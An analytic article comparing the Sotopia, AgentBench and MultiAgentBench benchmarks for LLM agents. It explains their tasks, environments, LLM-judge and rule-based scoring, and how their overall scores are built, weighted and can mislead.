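# Sotopia, AgentBench and MultiAgentBench: what they measure and how far their results can be compared

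## The three benchmarks and the terms needed to compare them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, used to give different AI models the same test. Sotopia, AgentBench and MultiAgentBench are benchmarks for agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Three different groups released them between August 2023 and March 2025. In AgentBench, a single agent does tasks on a computer, in a game or on a website. In Sotopia, two agents play characters with private goals who talk to each other. In MultiAgentBench, a group of agents works on a shared project or competes in a game or a sale.

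Sotopia, AgentBench and MultiAgentBench each give every model a score. Whether those scores measure the same thing, such as how good an agent the model is, depends a good deal on terms that the three papers use differently, starting with "agent".

### Agents, environments and episodes

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent is a language model that acts over several turns towards a goal, by sending messages or making tool calls (requests to run a program or search a website, for example). The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a turn as a sequence in which the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons, plans and picks an action. The agent then receives the result and stores it for the next turn.

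The benchmarks differ in how much of this machinery surrounds the model. In AgentBench and Sotopia, the agent is close to a bare model, with instructions and the history so far in its prompt. MultiAgentBench adds separate modules for memory, planning and communication, so its scores reflect the model together with a fair amount of software. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) also uses "agent" more broadly, to mean anyone with a character and a goal, including a human participant.

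The environment is the program or setting that receives an agent's actions and returns what the agent observes next. In one part of AgentBench, it is a Linux machine in an isolated container. The instructions to the model include a worked example in which the agent must find how many files a directory holds. The agent lists the directory, but the output is too long and gets cut short. The agent then runs a second command that counts the lines, gets 220, and submits that as its answer.

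*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) formally describes such a setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, R, U, O). S is the set of possible states of the environment, A the actions the agent can take, and T the rule by which an action turns one state into the next. R is the reward, U the set of task instructions, and O the observations. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state itself (the disk), only an observation of it (the cut-off listing). When a second party is involved, the hidden part of the state also includes what that party wants. In Sotopia, a character cannot see the other character's goal and has to work it out from the conversation.

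An episode is one run of a task, from the first turn to the end. In a January 2026 engineering post on agent evaluations, the AI company Anthropic calls an episode a "trial" and its full record a "transcript". It recommends running several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run. Part of that variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. AgentBench uses a temperature of 0 for reproducible results, MultiAgentBench uses 0.7, and Sotopia uses 1 for the agents to get varied conversations.

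### Two ways of giving a score

Each episode gets a score, and the benchmark score combines the scores from many episodes, usually by averaging them. AgentBench's Linux part, for example, has 144 test tasks, and its score is the percentage solved, so an agent that solves 36 of them gets 25.

The simplest way to score an individual episode is with a rule-based score, which is computed by fixed rules or program checks. Each Linux task in AgentBench comes with a list of small checking scripts, and the agent succeeds only if all of them finish without an error. For database instructions that change a table, a program computes a short fingerprint of the table after the agent has finished and compares it with the fingerprint of the correctly modified table. Two people who run the check on the same episode will get the same result, but the result can still be wrong. Anthropic, for example, describes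 a model that failed an evaluation as written but had found a better solution for the user.

Success in a conversation is rarely easy to check with a fixed rule, so it can instead be scored by an LLM judge, a language model that reads a transcript and assigns scores from written instructions. In one Sotopia scenario, a character is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. If they settle on $85, a rule that compared the price with each goal would fail both of them, although both came close. Sotopia gives the whole conversation to GPT-4, which scores how far each character achieved the goal with a whole number from 0 to 10 and a written reason. GPT-4 also scores six other dimensions, including believability and keeping secrets. The judge can give credit for a near miss, but the instructions don't specify whether $85 deserves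 a 5 or an 8.

Some scores combine counting with a language model's judgment. AgentBench includes lateral thinking puzzles, in which the agent is given a strange story and asks yes-or-no questions until it can explain what happened. The score is the share of the true story's key points that the agent has uncovered, but another language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, writes the list of key points and answers the questions. MultiAgentBench has a comparable measure, in which a language model logs the milestones a group has reached and which agents contributed to them, and a formula turns the log into a percentage.

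### Who built them, and what was missing

AgentBench, the first of the three, appeared in August 2023. Most of the researchers behind it were at Tsinghua University, with others at Ohio State University and UC Berkeley. Programs such as AutoGPT, which prompt a language model repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, had drawn wide public attention that year, and Liu and colleagues saw no standard way to tell how well a given model did this kind of work. Researchers had long used text-adventure games to test language agents, but those games offered a closed list of moves and mostly tested common sense. Newer simulators with graphics were far from practical uses and of little help in testing models that could only read text. Most agent benchmarks also covered a single environment. Liu and colleagues therefore assembled eight environments, grouped into code, games and the web, and tested 27 models in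 them. The abilities they set out to measure include following instructions, coding, finding knowledge, logical reasoning and common sense, but they do not name dealing with other agents.

Sotopia followed in October 2023, from the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It tests social intelligence, which Zhou and colleagues tie to how people pursue and balance social goals when they interact. Their opening example is sharing a blanket with a friend, where one person's wish to stay warm conflicts with the friend's wish for some space. Many existing tests of social intelligence had no interaction, and the interactive ones either covered one specific task or did not give participants a varied range of goals. To address this, Sotopia generates situations by combining 90 scenarios with 40 characters. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

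A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released MultiAgentBench (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and published it that July at the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. By that time many developers were building systems in which several LLM agents divide up a job, but existing benchmarks, according to the paper, either tested one agent at a time or stayed within a narrow domain. MultiAgentBench has six scenarios. In four of them the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building structures in Minecraft, finding out why a database is slow, or writing software. In the other two, the agents' goals conflict: Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the killers hidden among them, and bargaining between buyers and sellers. Besides the result, the benchmark measures how well the agents work together, using a coordination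 score.

### AgentBench as the odd one out

No task in AgentBench includes a second language-model agent with a stake in the outcome. The opponent in the card game is a simple program that picks moves at random or by fixed rules. The host of the lateral thinking puzzles is a language model, but it only referees, answering "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" and sometimes giving a hint. The agent therefore never has to persuade, trust or outbid anyone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a survey published that August, accordingly classifies AgentBench as neither a multi-agent nor a role-playing benchmark, while *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) classifies Sotopia as a multi-agent benchmark.

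AgentBench still belongs in the comparison because it became a common reference for what "agent ability" means. The January 2026 survey *AI Agent Systems* puts it first in a list of widely used agent benchmarks, and Qi and colleagues count it among the first to evaluate agents across such varied environments. It is also the first example Zhu and colleagues give of a test that overlooks interaction between agents when they explain the need for MultiAgentBench. They do not cite Sotopia, which had tested interaction between two agents 17 months earlier, even though their bargaining scenario closely resembles Sotopia's sale of the antique chair.

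| | AgentBench | Sotopia | MultiAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | One | Two | A group (five in the database scenario, four in bargaining) |
| Type of task | Practical jobs in software, games and websites | Role-played conversation with private goals | Shared projects, plus Werewolf and bargaining |
| Who the other party is | No other agent; a scripted opponent in the card game, a gpt-3.5-turbo host in the puzzles | A second character, played by a model or a person | Teammates, trading partners or rivals; in Werewolf, a team of killers always played by GPT-4o |
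| Who assigns the score | Program checks; in the puzzles, a system built on gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4, with human raters on a sample of 200 episodes | Results: rules in four scenarios, an LLM judge in research and bargaining. Coordination: an LLM judge |
| Number of tasks | 1,091 in the test set | 450 | 100 per scenario, but 50 for the database |
| Models first tested | 27, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and open models of up to 70 billion parameters | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-70b-chat, MPT-30b-chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and three Llama 3 models |

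"Task" means one test problem throughout the table, though MultiAgentBench uses the word for a whole scenario with its 100 test cases. The paper's main text gives 100 cases for the database scenario, but its appendix gives 50. The main text also lists coding among the scenarios scored by rules, whereas the appendix describes ratings on a five-point scale with bonus points for innovative solutions, and it is hard to see how a fixed rule would award those. The number of tasks is a poor guide to the amount of testing. AgentBench's 1,091 tasks take around 13,000 calls to the model because most of them run over many turns, and every pairing of Sotopia's four models played through all 450 of its tasks.

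The last row matters for comparing the original results, because no snapshot (a dated, fixed version of a model) is on all three lists. AgentBench and Sotopia both tested Llama-2-70b-chat and the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613). All three studies tested GPT-3.5, but each used a different version.

The models on those first lists are long out of date, but researchers still use the benchmarks. In October 2026, *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) rated thirteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on Sotopia's seven dimensions. The benchmarks differ in who the other party is and in who or what does the scoring, which raises the questions of what a score on each one measures about a model's social ability and whether scores from different benchmarks can be compared at all.

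## Social interaction: how Sotopia builds and scores a conversation

Sotopia is the only one of the three benchmarks in which every task is a conversation. Zhou and colleagues use "interaction" to mean an exchange over several turns in which each participant has a goal and can speak, gesture or act to reach it. The best move depends on what the other participant does, so nobody could write an answer key in advance. In one of their examples, a seller wants at least $3,400 for a used BMW. The seller can ask for more if the buyer opens with a high offer, but has to argue that the car is worth more or threaten to walk away if the buyer opens very low.

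Many earlier tests of social intelligence had answer keys. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains about 38,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday situations. In one, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the choices for what Alex will want to do next are to taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. People chose the right answer 84% of the time and the best language model tested 64.5%, while random guessing would get 33%. Researchers call such a test static because the situation is already over when the model reads it, and the model's answer can't change it. Models have since scored close to the maximum on parts of several static tests, according to *SocialVeil* (2026).

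The distinction matters because several results suggest that models that answer well often don't interact well. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b-chat scored below GPT-3.5 on all seven of Sotopia's dimensions, although it had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several static tests of language understanding. They suspect that Llama had less training on human feedback. They also note that some of the static results may come from other versions of GPT-3.5, which weakens the comparison.

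Later work measured the gap more directly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SocialEval*, had models and graduate students steer the main character of a branching story towards a goal by choosing what the character says. The same participants also answered multiple-choice questions about the social skills those lines show. The best model trailed the average person by only 3.2 points on the questions in Chinese and 4.6 in English. In steering the story, it trailed by 23.8 and 17.2 points. (Even the steering offered a fixed list of lines, so this test sits somewhere between SocialIQA and a free conversation.)

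*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) found something similar using real chats from a Chinese social networking app. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.04 out of 10 for explaining the other person's motives, while a human expert scored 5.68, but the expert's replies scored higher than the model's, 6.40 to 5.94. I put less weight on this result because the expert was a single graduate student and the scoring of explanations favored the longer, more detailed ones that models write.

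The largest gap comes from *EnactToM* (2026), which tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. On its hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about other agents' beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks that required acting on those beliefs. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind tests, reports cases of the opposite pattern, in which models adapted well to a partner whose behavior they predicted badly.

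### Building 450 tasks

A Sotopia task consists of a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 draft this material and then checked and corrected it by hand. For 60 of the 90 scenarios, they gave GPT-4 a short situation from an existing dataset and asked for a scenario in which the two sides might disagree at first on one point. Twenty of those situations came from SocialIQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions. The other 30 came from templates filled with data from two collections of dialogues, one about haggling over classified ads and one about finding mutual friends.

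The 40 characters are 20 men, 18 women and two nonbinary people, aged 21 to 63. Each has an occupation, personality traits, moral and personal values, and a decision-making style. Each also has a secret and a piece of information that other people know.

How much of the other's profile a character can see depends on their relationship, which is one of five types. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except the other's secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see nothing. Characters cannot see each other's goals in any of these relationships.

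These rules change what a good conversation looks like. For example, a character might want a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. If the partner's profile shows that they value conformity, an appeal to good manners might work. If the partner is caring and reads feelings well, saying that the texting hurts might work better. A character who is talking to a stranger has to learn these things during the conversation.

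The relationship also limits who can appear in a scenario. A family dinner, for example, needs relatives. Zhou and colleagues therefore drew each scenario's five pairs from the characters that fit, which gave 450 tasks. This is a small sample of the possible combinations, since forty characters form 780 pairs and there would be 70,200 combinations of pair and scenario without the relationship limits. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the tasks come in groups of five that share a situation and differ only in the characters.

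### What happens in an episode

At the start of an episode, each model receives the scenario, its own character's profile and goal, and the parts of the other character's profile it is allowed to see. According to the prompt reprinted in *Socio-Foundation* (2026), the model should imagine that it is the character, try its best to achieve the goal in a way that fits the character's traits, and keep the conversation natural and free of repetition.

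The two agents then take turns. On each turn, an agent picks one of five types of action:

- speak
- communicate without words, for example by smiling or hugging
- take a physical action, such as playing music or calling 911
- do nothing
- leave, which ends the episode

For speech, gestures and physical actions, the agent also writes out the content in words. If nobody leaves, the episode stops after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it.

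Sotopia's environment only adds each physical action to the record of the conversation. If an agent calls 911, no police arrive unless the other agent acts as if they had. In AgentBench's Linux tasks, by contrast, a command changes real files on a disk.

The shared-blanket scenario shows how an episode runs. Two friends, Mia and William, are camping on a cold night with a single blanket. William's goal is to keep it, and Mia's is to get him to share. Mia asks for the blanket, and William says that he is cold and needs it more. She suggests sharing it, but he isn't comfortable lying that close. Mia gives up, puts on more clothes and moves away from him, which ends the episode. She has not achieved her goal, and the friendship seems worse than before.

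Formally, Sotopia is a many-agent version of the partially observable process that AgentBench uses, except that each agent's reward is seven numbers, one for each dimension, instead of a single number. An episode with two characters therefore produces 14 scores.

### Goals that cannot both be met

With its asking price of $100 and private goals of $80 for the buyer and $90 for the seller, the antique chair makes the conflict between goals easy to measure. Call the final price p. The buyer fully succeeds only if p is at most 80, and the seller only if p is at least 90, so no price satisfies both. For any price in between, the buyer misses the goal by p − 80 dollars and the seller by 90 − p dollars, and the two shortfalls always add up to $10:

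(p − 80) + (90 − p) = 10

If the buyer's target is $80 and the seller's is $90, a price of $85 leaves each side $5 short. At $80, the buyer succeeds completely and the seller misses by $10. Skill at bargaining can move the shortfall from one side to the other but can't remove it. If the same model plays both characters, it loses as the seller whatever it gains by being a tougher buyer.

In other sales, both sides can succeed. In the scenarios built from classified ads, the buyer's target comes from the original data. The seller's target is the asking price divided by 1 plus a random markup, which Zhou and colleagues drew from an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.5. In one scenario, a Samsung phone has an asking price of $650, a buyer's target of $454 and a seller's target of $610, so the goals are $156 apart. But any markup above 43% would have put the seller's target below the buyer's,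 and both could have succeeded. With the distribution as described, this would happen in about four draws out of five. The best possible result for a pair therefore differs from scenario to scenario, which makes it hard to tell how far an average goal completion score of, say, 7.6 out of 10 falls short of the best achievable average.

### Seven dimensions and one average

GPT-4 scores each character on seven dimensions. The instructions for the human raters include examples that make the scales easier to grasp.

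| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates | Example from the guidance for human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 9 for a character who wanted to start a romance and left with contact details and a plan to meet |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behavior is natural and fits the character | Raters check for needless repetition and excessive politeness |
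| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | Learning a used car's mileage and condition does not deserve a 10 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship or the character's reputation got better or worse | 5 would turn strangers into best friends; simply reaching an agreement earns 0 or 1 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses of money, goods or prospects | 1 for a pizza |
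| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secrets and hidden intentions | 0 if nothing came out, −10 for leaking a critical secret |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | −10 for a felony, a small deduction for impoliteness |

A score of zero is the best possible for secrets and social rules, as *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) points out, but for relationships and money it means that nothing changed. An agent that stayed silent for the whole episode would presumably get the best possible score for keeping secrets.

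The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven numbers. With the ranges above, it can run from −30/7 to 40/7, or about −4.29 to 5.71. Two later papers, *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), give −25/7 to 45/7. The 2026 paper lists financial benefits as 0 to 10 rather than −5 to 5, which would account for the difference.

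The 2023 tests ran all 16 ordered pairs of the four models on every task, for a total of 7,200 episodes. *E2SIM* (2026) counts 7,049 of these as usable in the released data. The table gives each model's average over its different partners. The last two rows are calculated from the seven averages above them.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b-chat | MPT-30b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
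| Goal completion | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Secret | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Sum | 23.17 | 20.53 | 17.65 | 13.08 |
| Overall score (sum divided by 7) | 3.31 | 2.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 |

Human raters put the first three models in the same order, with overall scores of 2.81, 2.18 and 1.48, and did not rate MPT. GPT-4's agreement with human raters varies a lot by dimension. A weak partner lowers a stronger model's score, and these averages include such pairings.

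Believability supplies 9.28 of GPT-4's 23.17 points, or 40%, more than the 33% from goal completion, which Zhou and colleagues treat as the main driver of behavior. Secrets and social rules together subtract 0.21 points, less than 1% of the total. These shares depend partly on where each scale places its zero. *ALSO* (2026) rescales each dimension to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, and on that scale secrets and social rules would be GPT-4's two best dimensions. But since all seven ranges are 10 points wide, the rescaling only adds a constant to the average and divides it by 10. The four models would get about 0.76, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.62, in the same order and with gaps in the same proportion.

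The dimensions that drive differences in the overall score depend on which models are compared. GPT-4's sum is 2.64 points above GPT-3.5's, and goal completion accounts for 1.17 of these points, relationships for 0.71 and believability for only 0.13. Believability adds to both models' totals but hardly distinguishes them. It matters more when GPT-4 is compared with MPT, which often failed to stay in character. Believability accounts for 3.11 of the 10.09 points between those two models.

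The scores for secrets and social rules do not separate the models. The weakest model has the best score for secrets, and GPT-4 ties for the worst. Models did leak secrets, however. In one episode, two inmates talk shortly before an execution. One of them, a police officer called Sasha Ramirez, wants the other to confess, but the model playing Sasha opens by revealing the character's own secret, a cover-up of her brother's crime. Such failures barely affect the overall score, because they are averaged over hundreds of episodes and then divided by seven. Because the seven scores have different ranges, *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports the average alongside them rather than in their place. I think anyone using the average should do at least that.

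### People against GPT-4 on the hard tasks

Zhou and colleagues also had people play the characters. They didn't have the resources to do this for all 450 tasks, so they picked 20 hard ones and called them Sotopia-hard. To measure how hard a task was for GPT-4, they first estimated the best result that any model might plausibly get on it, taking the average score plus three standard deviations (a measure of how much the scores vary). They then estimated the worst result that GPT-4 might get, its average minus three standard deviations. The difference between the two is the difficulty:

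difficulty = highest plausible score of any model − lowest plausible score of GPT-4

They capped both estimates at the ends of the scale. If some model could plausibly reach 9 on a task and GPT-4 could fall to 2, the difficulty is 7. A task on which every model reliably fails gets a low value, so the rule favors tasks that look doable but on which GPT-4 does badly or erratically. The 20 tasks with the highest values were mostly hard for the other models too. (Later papers use the name for a larger set. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), for example, has 70 tasks from 14 scenarios.)

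The participants typed into a chat interface without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a model. They produced 20 episodes between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4, so each row below is based on about 40 performances. The last column is again the average of the seven published scores.

| Who played the character | Goal completion, rated by GPT-4 | Goal completion, rated by people | Overall score, rated by GPT-4 |
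|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, talking with a person | 4.85 | 5.25 | 2.59 |
| A person, talking with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 | 2.68 |
| A person, talking with a person | 6.15 | 6.05 | 2.72 |

People achieved their goals better than GPT-4 did, whether their partner was GPT-4 or another person. Both differences are statistically significant in GPT-4's own ratings. Human raters also scored people above GPT-4, but only their score of 6.53 is significantly higher. They rated people higher when the partner was GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 as the judge rated people higher when the partner was another person. People's lead over GPT-4 therefore looks fairly solid, but the small difference between their scores with the two kinds of partner probably means little.

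People talking with people scored 27% higher than the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 on goal completion but only 5% higher overall, so the averages alone would have made GPT-4 look about as socially capable as a person. GPT-4 was slightly more believable than people by its own ratings. People also lost 0.60 points on social rules when they talked with GPT-4, which lost none.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because Zhou and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-4 had trouble with, without also selecting for tasks that people found hard. On the full set, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 for goal completion with other models as partners, but there is no comparable human figure. The study shows that people did better where GPT-4 was weak, but it can't show how large the gap was across ordinary conversations.

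The transcripts give some idea of why GPT-4 fell short. When it was buying the Samsung phone with a target of $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly that, so haggling could only push the price above its goal. Human buyers started lower. In one episode, the seller proposed $620 and mentioned that this was slightly above the target price, which revealed a goal the buyer was not supposed to know. The human buyer then offered $400, arguing that a private sale came without a warranty and that the phone might not be new. People were also more stubborn. When two characters had to agree on what music to listen to, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people held out for what they wanted.

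GPT-4 was also much wordier, averaging 45.5 words per turn against 16.8 for people. It would restate what the other person had said before answering, whereas people usually just answered. Zhou and colleagues think that training on human feedback had made it overly helpful. None of the seven dimensions rates length directly, so this difference probably had little effect on the scores, although anyone reading the transcripts would notice it.

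These results are from 2023 and describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), an offshoot of Sotopia, provides a more recent but much smaller comparison between people and models. It uses different tasks to test how well agents share and protect information in a group. People scored 0.84 on its main measure, and the best system, GPT-5 with an added coaching method, scored 0.62. The gap was widest in asking others for the right information. But the human score comes from only five scenarios with three participants each, and the scale is unrelated to Sotopia's seven dimensions, so comparing the two gaps can't show whether models have caught up since 2023.

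## Acting alone in an environment: how AgentBench tests one agent

In one of AgentBench's web shopping tasks, the agent has to buy a queen-size bedspread in the color redwood for less than $70. Every product on the site has a fixed price, so the agent only has to find one that meets the requirements. The buyer of Sotopia's antique chair also has a price in mind, but has to negotiate with a seller who wants more.

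A single-agent task differs from a conversation in how one state leads to the next. Liu and colleagues describe this step formally with a rule, T, which in AgentBench belongs to the environment alone. A Linux machine, for example, responds to a command in the same way whatever the agent's goal. In a conversation, the next state also depends on the other participant's goals and on what they think the agent wants. An AgentBench agent has to understand its instructions, but it does not have to discover another participant's goals or negotiate with one.

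The tasks are difficult because the agent must explore, keep track of its progress and stick to a plan. In one household task, the agent must put a clean bar of soap on a bathroom countertop. GPT-4 searched four cabinets, two sinks and the toilet, and wrongly concluded that there was no soap. When nothing happened, it checked the countertop, found the soap there, washed it and put it back. On the same task, GPT-3.5 opened and closed the first cabinet over and over. It kept trying to examine the second cabinet without first walking to it, and the environment kept returning a description of the first one. This probably happened because AgentBench replaces an invalid household action with the most similar valid one, which here would be to examine the cabinet in front of the agent.

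The model gets little help beyond a prompt to reason briefly before acting. Once the record of the episode passes about 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), AgentBench drops the oldest turns, keeps the instructions and adds a note of how many messages are missing.

### The eight environments

The table lists each environment's main score, test set size and the number of turns Liu and colleagues expect a problem to take.

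| Environment | Example of a task | Main score | Test problems | Expected turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Make all files in a folder read-only, except one's own | Share of problems solved | 144 | 8 |
| Database | Mark every student with a grade over 60 as "PASS" | Share solved, averaged over reading, inserting and updating data | 300 | 5 |
| Knowledge graph | Find the instruments played by Nobel Prize winners born in Minnesota | F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers | 150 | 15 |
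| Card game | Win a battle between two teams of four fish | Reward that combines wins and damage | 20 | 30 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Work out the true story behind a riddle | Share of the story's key points found | 50 | 25 |
| Household | Put a clean bar of soap on the countertop | Share solved | 50 | 35 |
| Web shopping | Buy a redwood bedspread for under $70 | How well the purchase matches the request | 200 | 5 |
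| Web browsing | Find a recent post with over 10,000 upvotes and upvote it | Share of individual steps that are correct | 100 | 10 |

The first version of the paper lists 177 web browsing problems, for a total of 1,091 problems across all tasks, while the version published at a 2024 conference lists 100, for a total of 1,014. The web browsing scores are the same in both versions, and nearly all of them are whole percentages, which suggests that the original tests also used 100 problems.

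A score of 50 means something different in each environment. For a knowledge graph question, the agent searches Freebase, a database of 3 billion facts about more than 45 million things. It has seven search tools and can take at most 15 actions. Its score is F1, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found. An agent that returns two of the four correct answers and no wrong ones gets 67. In web shopping, a purchase gets partial credit for each requested feature, each option such as size or color, and a price within the limit. If the request names two features, one option and a price limit, a product of the right type that lacks only one feature earns 75% of the credit.

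Web browsing is the closest to a static test, because its pages are snapshots that annotators saved while doing the task themselves. At each step, a small model narrows the page down to the 10 most likely buttons, links and fields, and the agent chooses among them in multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's score of 29 means it got 29% of the steps right. The best models of 2023 completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

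### Two games that look social

AgentBench's card game and puzzles seem to test little of how an agent deals with others. The card game has an opponent but no dialogue, and the puzzles involve dialogue with a host that has no stake in the result. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes puzzle games separately from social deduction games, which it says require effective dialogue as well as logical analysis.

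The card game, Aquawar, comes from a student programming competition at Tsinghua University. Each player has four fish with 400 health points each, and the player with more fish alive at the end wins. The opponent is one of two scripts. One picks its moves at random. The other attacks all enemy fish at once if it can, looks for a chance to finish off a fish with one hit, and otherwise uses a special skill or a normal attack.

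In half of the test, the players also guess which enemy fish is which, and this part looks the most like reading an opponent. In the sample game that Liu and colleagues print, both sides have the same four fish, and the agent knows the types but not their positions:

| | Counterattacks when a teammate is weak | Spreads damage among its teammates |
|---|---|---|
| **Can attack all enemies at once** | Spray | Eel |
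| **Can hurt a teammate to gain strength** | Flame | Sunfish |

If an enemy fish attacks the whole team at once, it must be Spray or Eel. If it later spreads the damage from a hit among its teammates, it must be Eel. A correct guess takes 50 health points from every enemy fish. A human opponent could hide Eel's identity by holding back its team-wide attack, and the agent would then have to work out why. The second script uses that attack whenever it can, and the first has no strategy. The agent is therefore working out hidden facts from visible clues, much as it would on a Linux machine.

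Liu and colleagues contradict themselves on how they score the game. Their main text gives the win rate, while their list of metrics gives a "reward", which the appendix defines as follows:

reward = 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate

The damage rate compares the damage the agent inflicts with the total health. The published scores must be rewards rather than win rates, because several models scored 0.1, and a single win in 20 games would give a win rate of 5%. A model that loses every game can still earn up to 30 points for damage, so a score of 30 or less doesn't show that a model won any games. Of the original 27 models, 23 scored in that range. GPT-4 scored 74.5, which implies that it won at least 64% of its games, since damage can supply at most 30 of those points.

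The host of the puzzles, gpt-3.5-turbo, has the true story and may answer "irrelevant" only when the story can't settle a question. It may give a hint if the agent is close to the truth or stuck. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a similar game in which a person thinks of an object and answers the AI's yes-or-no questions. A person might answer carelessly or misleadingly, but AgentBench instructs its host to be accurate and helpful, so the agent has no reason to ask about the host's motives.

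The host's competence still matters, because the same model also scores the agent. It turns each question and answer into a statement, merges the statements into one sentence and checks whether that sentence contains each key point. In one puzzle, people go to an abandoned building at night to test a claim that its stairs have one step fewer after dark, and the next day they find no stairs at all. One of the five key points is that they broke down in terror, but the true story printed in AgentBench doesn't mention this, so an agent could work out the whole story and still miss that point.

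Liu and colleagues compared the system with human evaluation. They report that it can match human evaluation on the main measure, the share of key points found. On two secondary measures, including how relevant the agent's questions were, the system was more lenient than people, especially towards open models. Liu and colleagues planned to train a dedicated host to make the scoring more precise.

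### The overall score and its ceiling

AgentBench combines the eight results into an overall score (OA). A plain average would favor the environments with high scores. The average model got 30.7 in web shopping and 3.5 in the puzzles, so shopping would supply 28% of its total and the puzzles 3%. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average that the original 27 models achieved in that environment, and then take the mean of the eight results:

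OA = (1/8) × sum of (score ÷ average score of the 27 models)

A model that matches the 2023 average in every environment scores 1. The table shows the calculation of GPT-4's score and the most that each environment could contribute.

| Environment | Average of the 27 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 ÷ average | Perfect score ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 9.26 |
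| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 7.69 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 7.19 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 8.33 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 28.57 |
| Household | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 7.69 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 3.26 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 8.62 |
| **Sum** | | | **32.06** | **80.62** |
| **Sum ÷ 8** | | | **4.01** | **10.08** |

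GPT-4's score of 4.01 is about four times the average of the 2023 models and about 40% of the maximum of 10.1. Readers can easily misread a score of 4 as a mark out of 5 or 10.

The puzzles supply 28.57 of the 80.62 points in the last column, or 35% of a perfect score. Their weight is this high only because the 2023 models did so badly at them, with 11 of the 27 scoring zero, and a lower average gives a task more weight. One extra percentage point in the puzzles adds almost nine times as much to the overall score as one in web shopping. If GPT-4 had found every key point in the puzzles, its overall score would have risen from 4.01 to 6.99, while a perfect web shopping score would have raised it only to 4.17.

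The effect grows as models improve. A model that is perfect in the other seven environments but finds no key points in the puzzles gets an overall score of 6.5, while one that scores 60 in those seven and finds every key point gets 7.5. This is awkward for a benchmark of general agent ability, particularly since the puzzles are the only environment in which a language model, rather than a program, decides whether the agent is right.

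The weights also affect one of the conclusions that Liu and colleagues draw. Vicuna-13b and Llama-2-13b share the same base model, but Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Vicuna's overall score was 0.93 against Llama's 0.77, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that high-quality training data makes better agents. But Vicuna scored 8.0 in the puzzles and Llama scored zero. Without the puzzles, and with the other weights unchanged, Llama leads by 0.88 to 0.74. (Llama's lead in turn depends on its better result in just 20 card games.)

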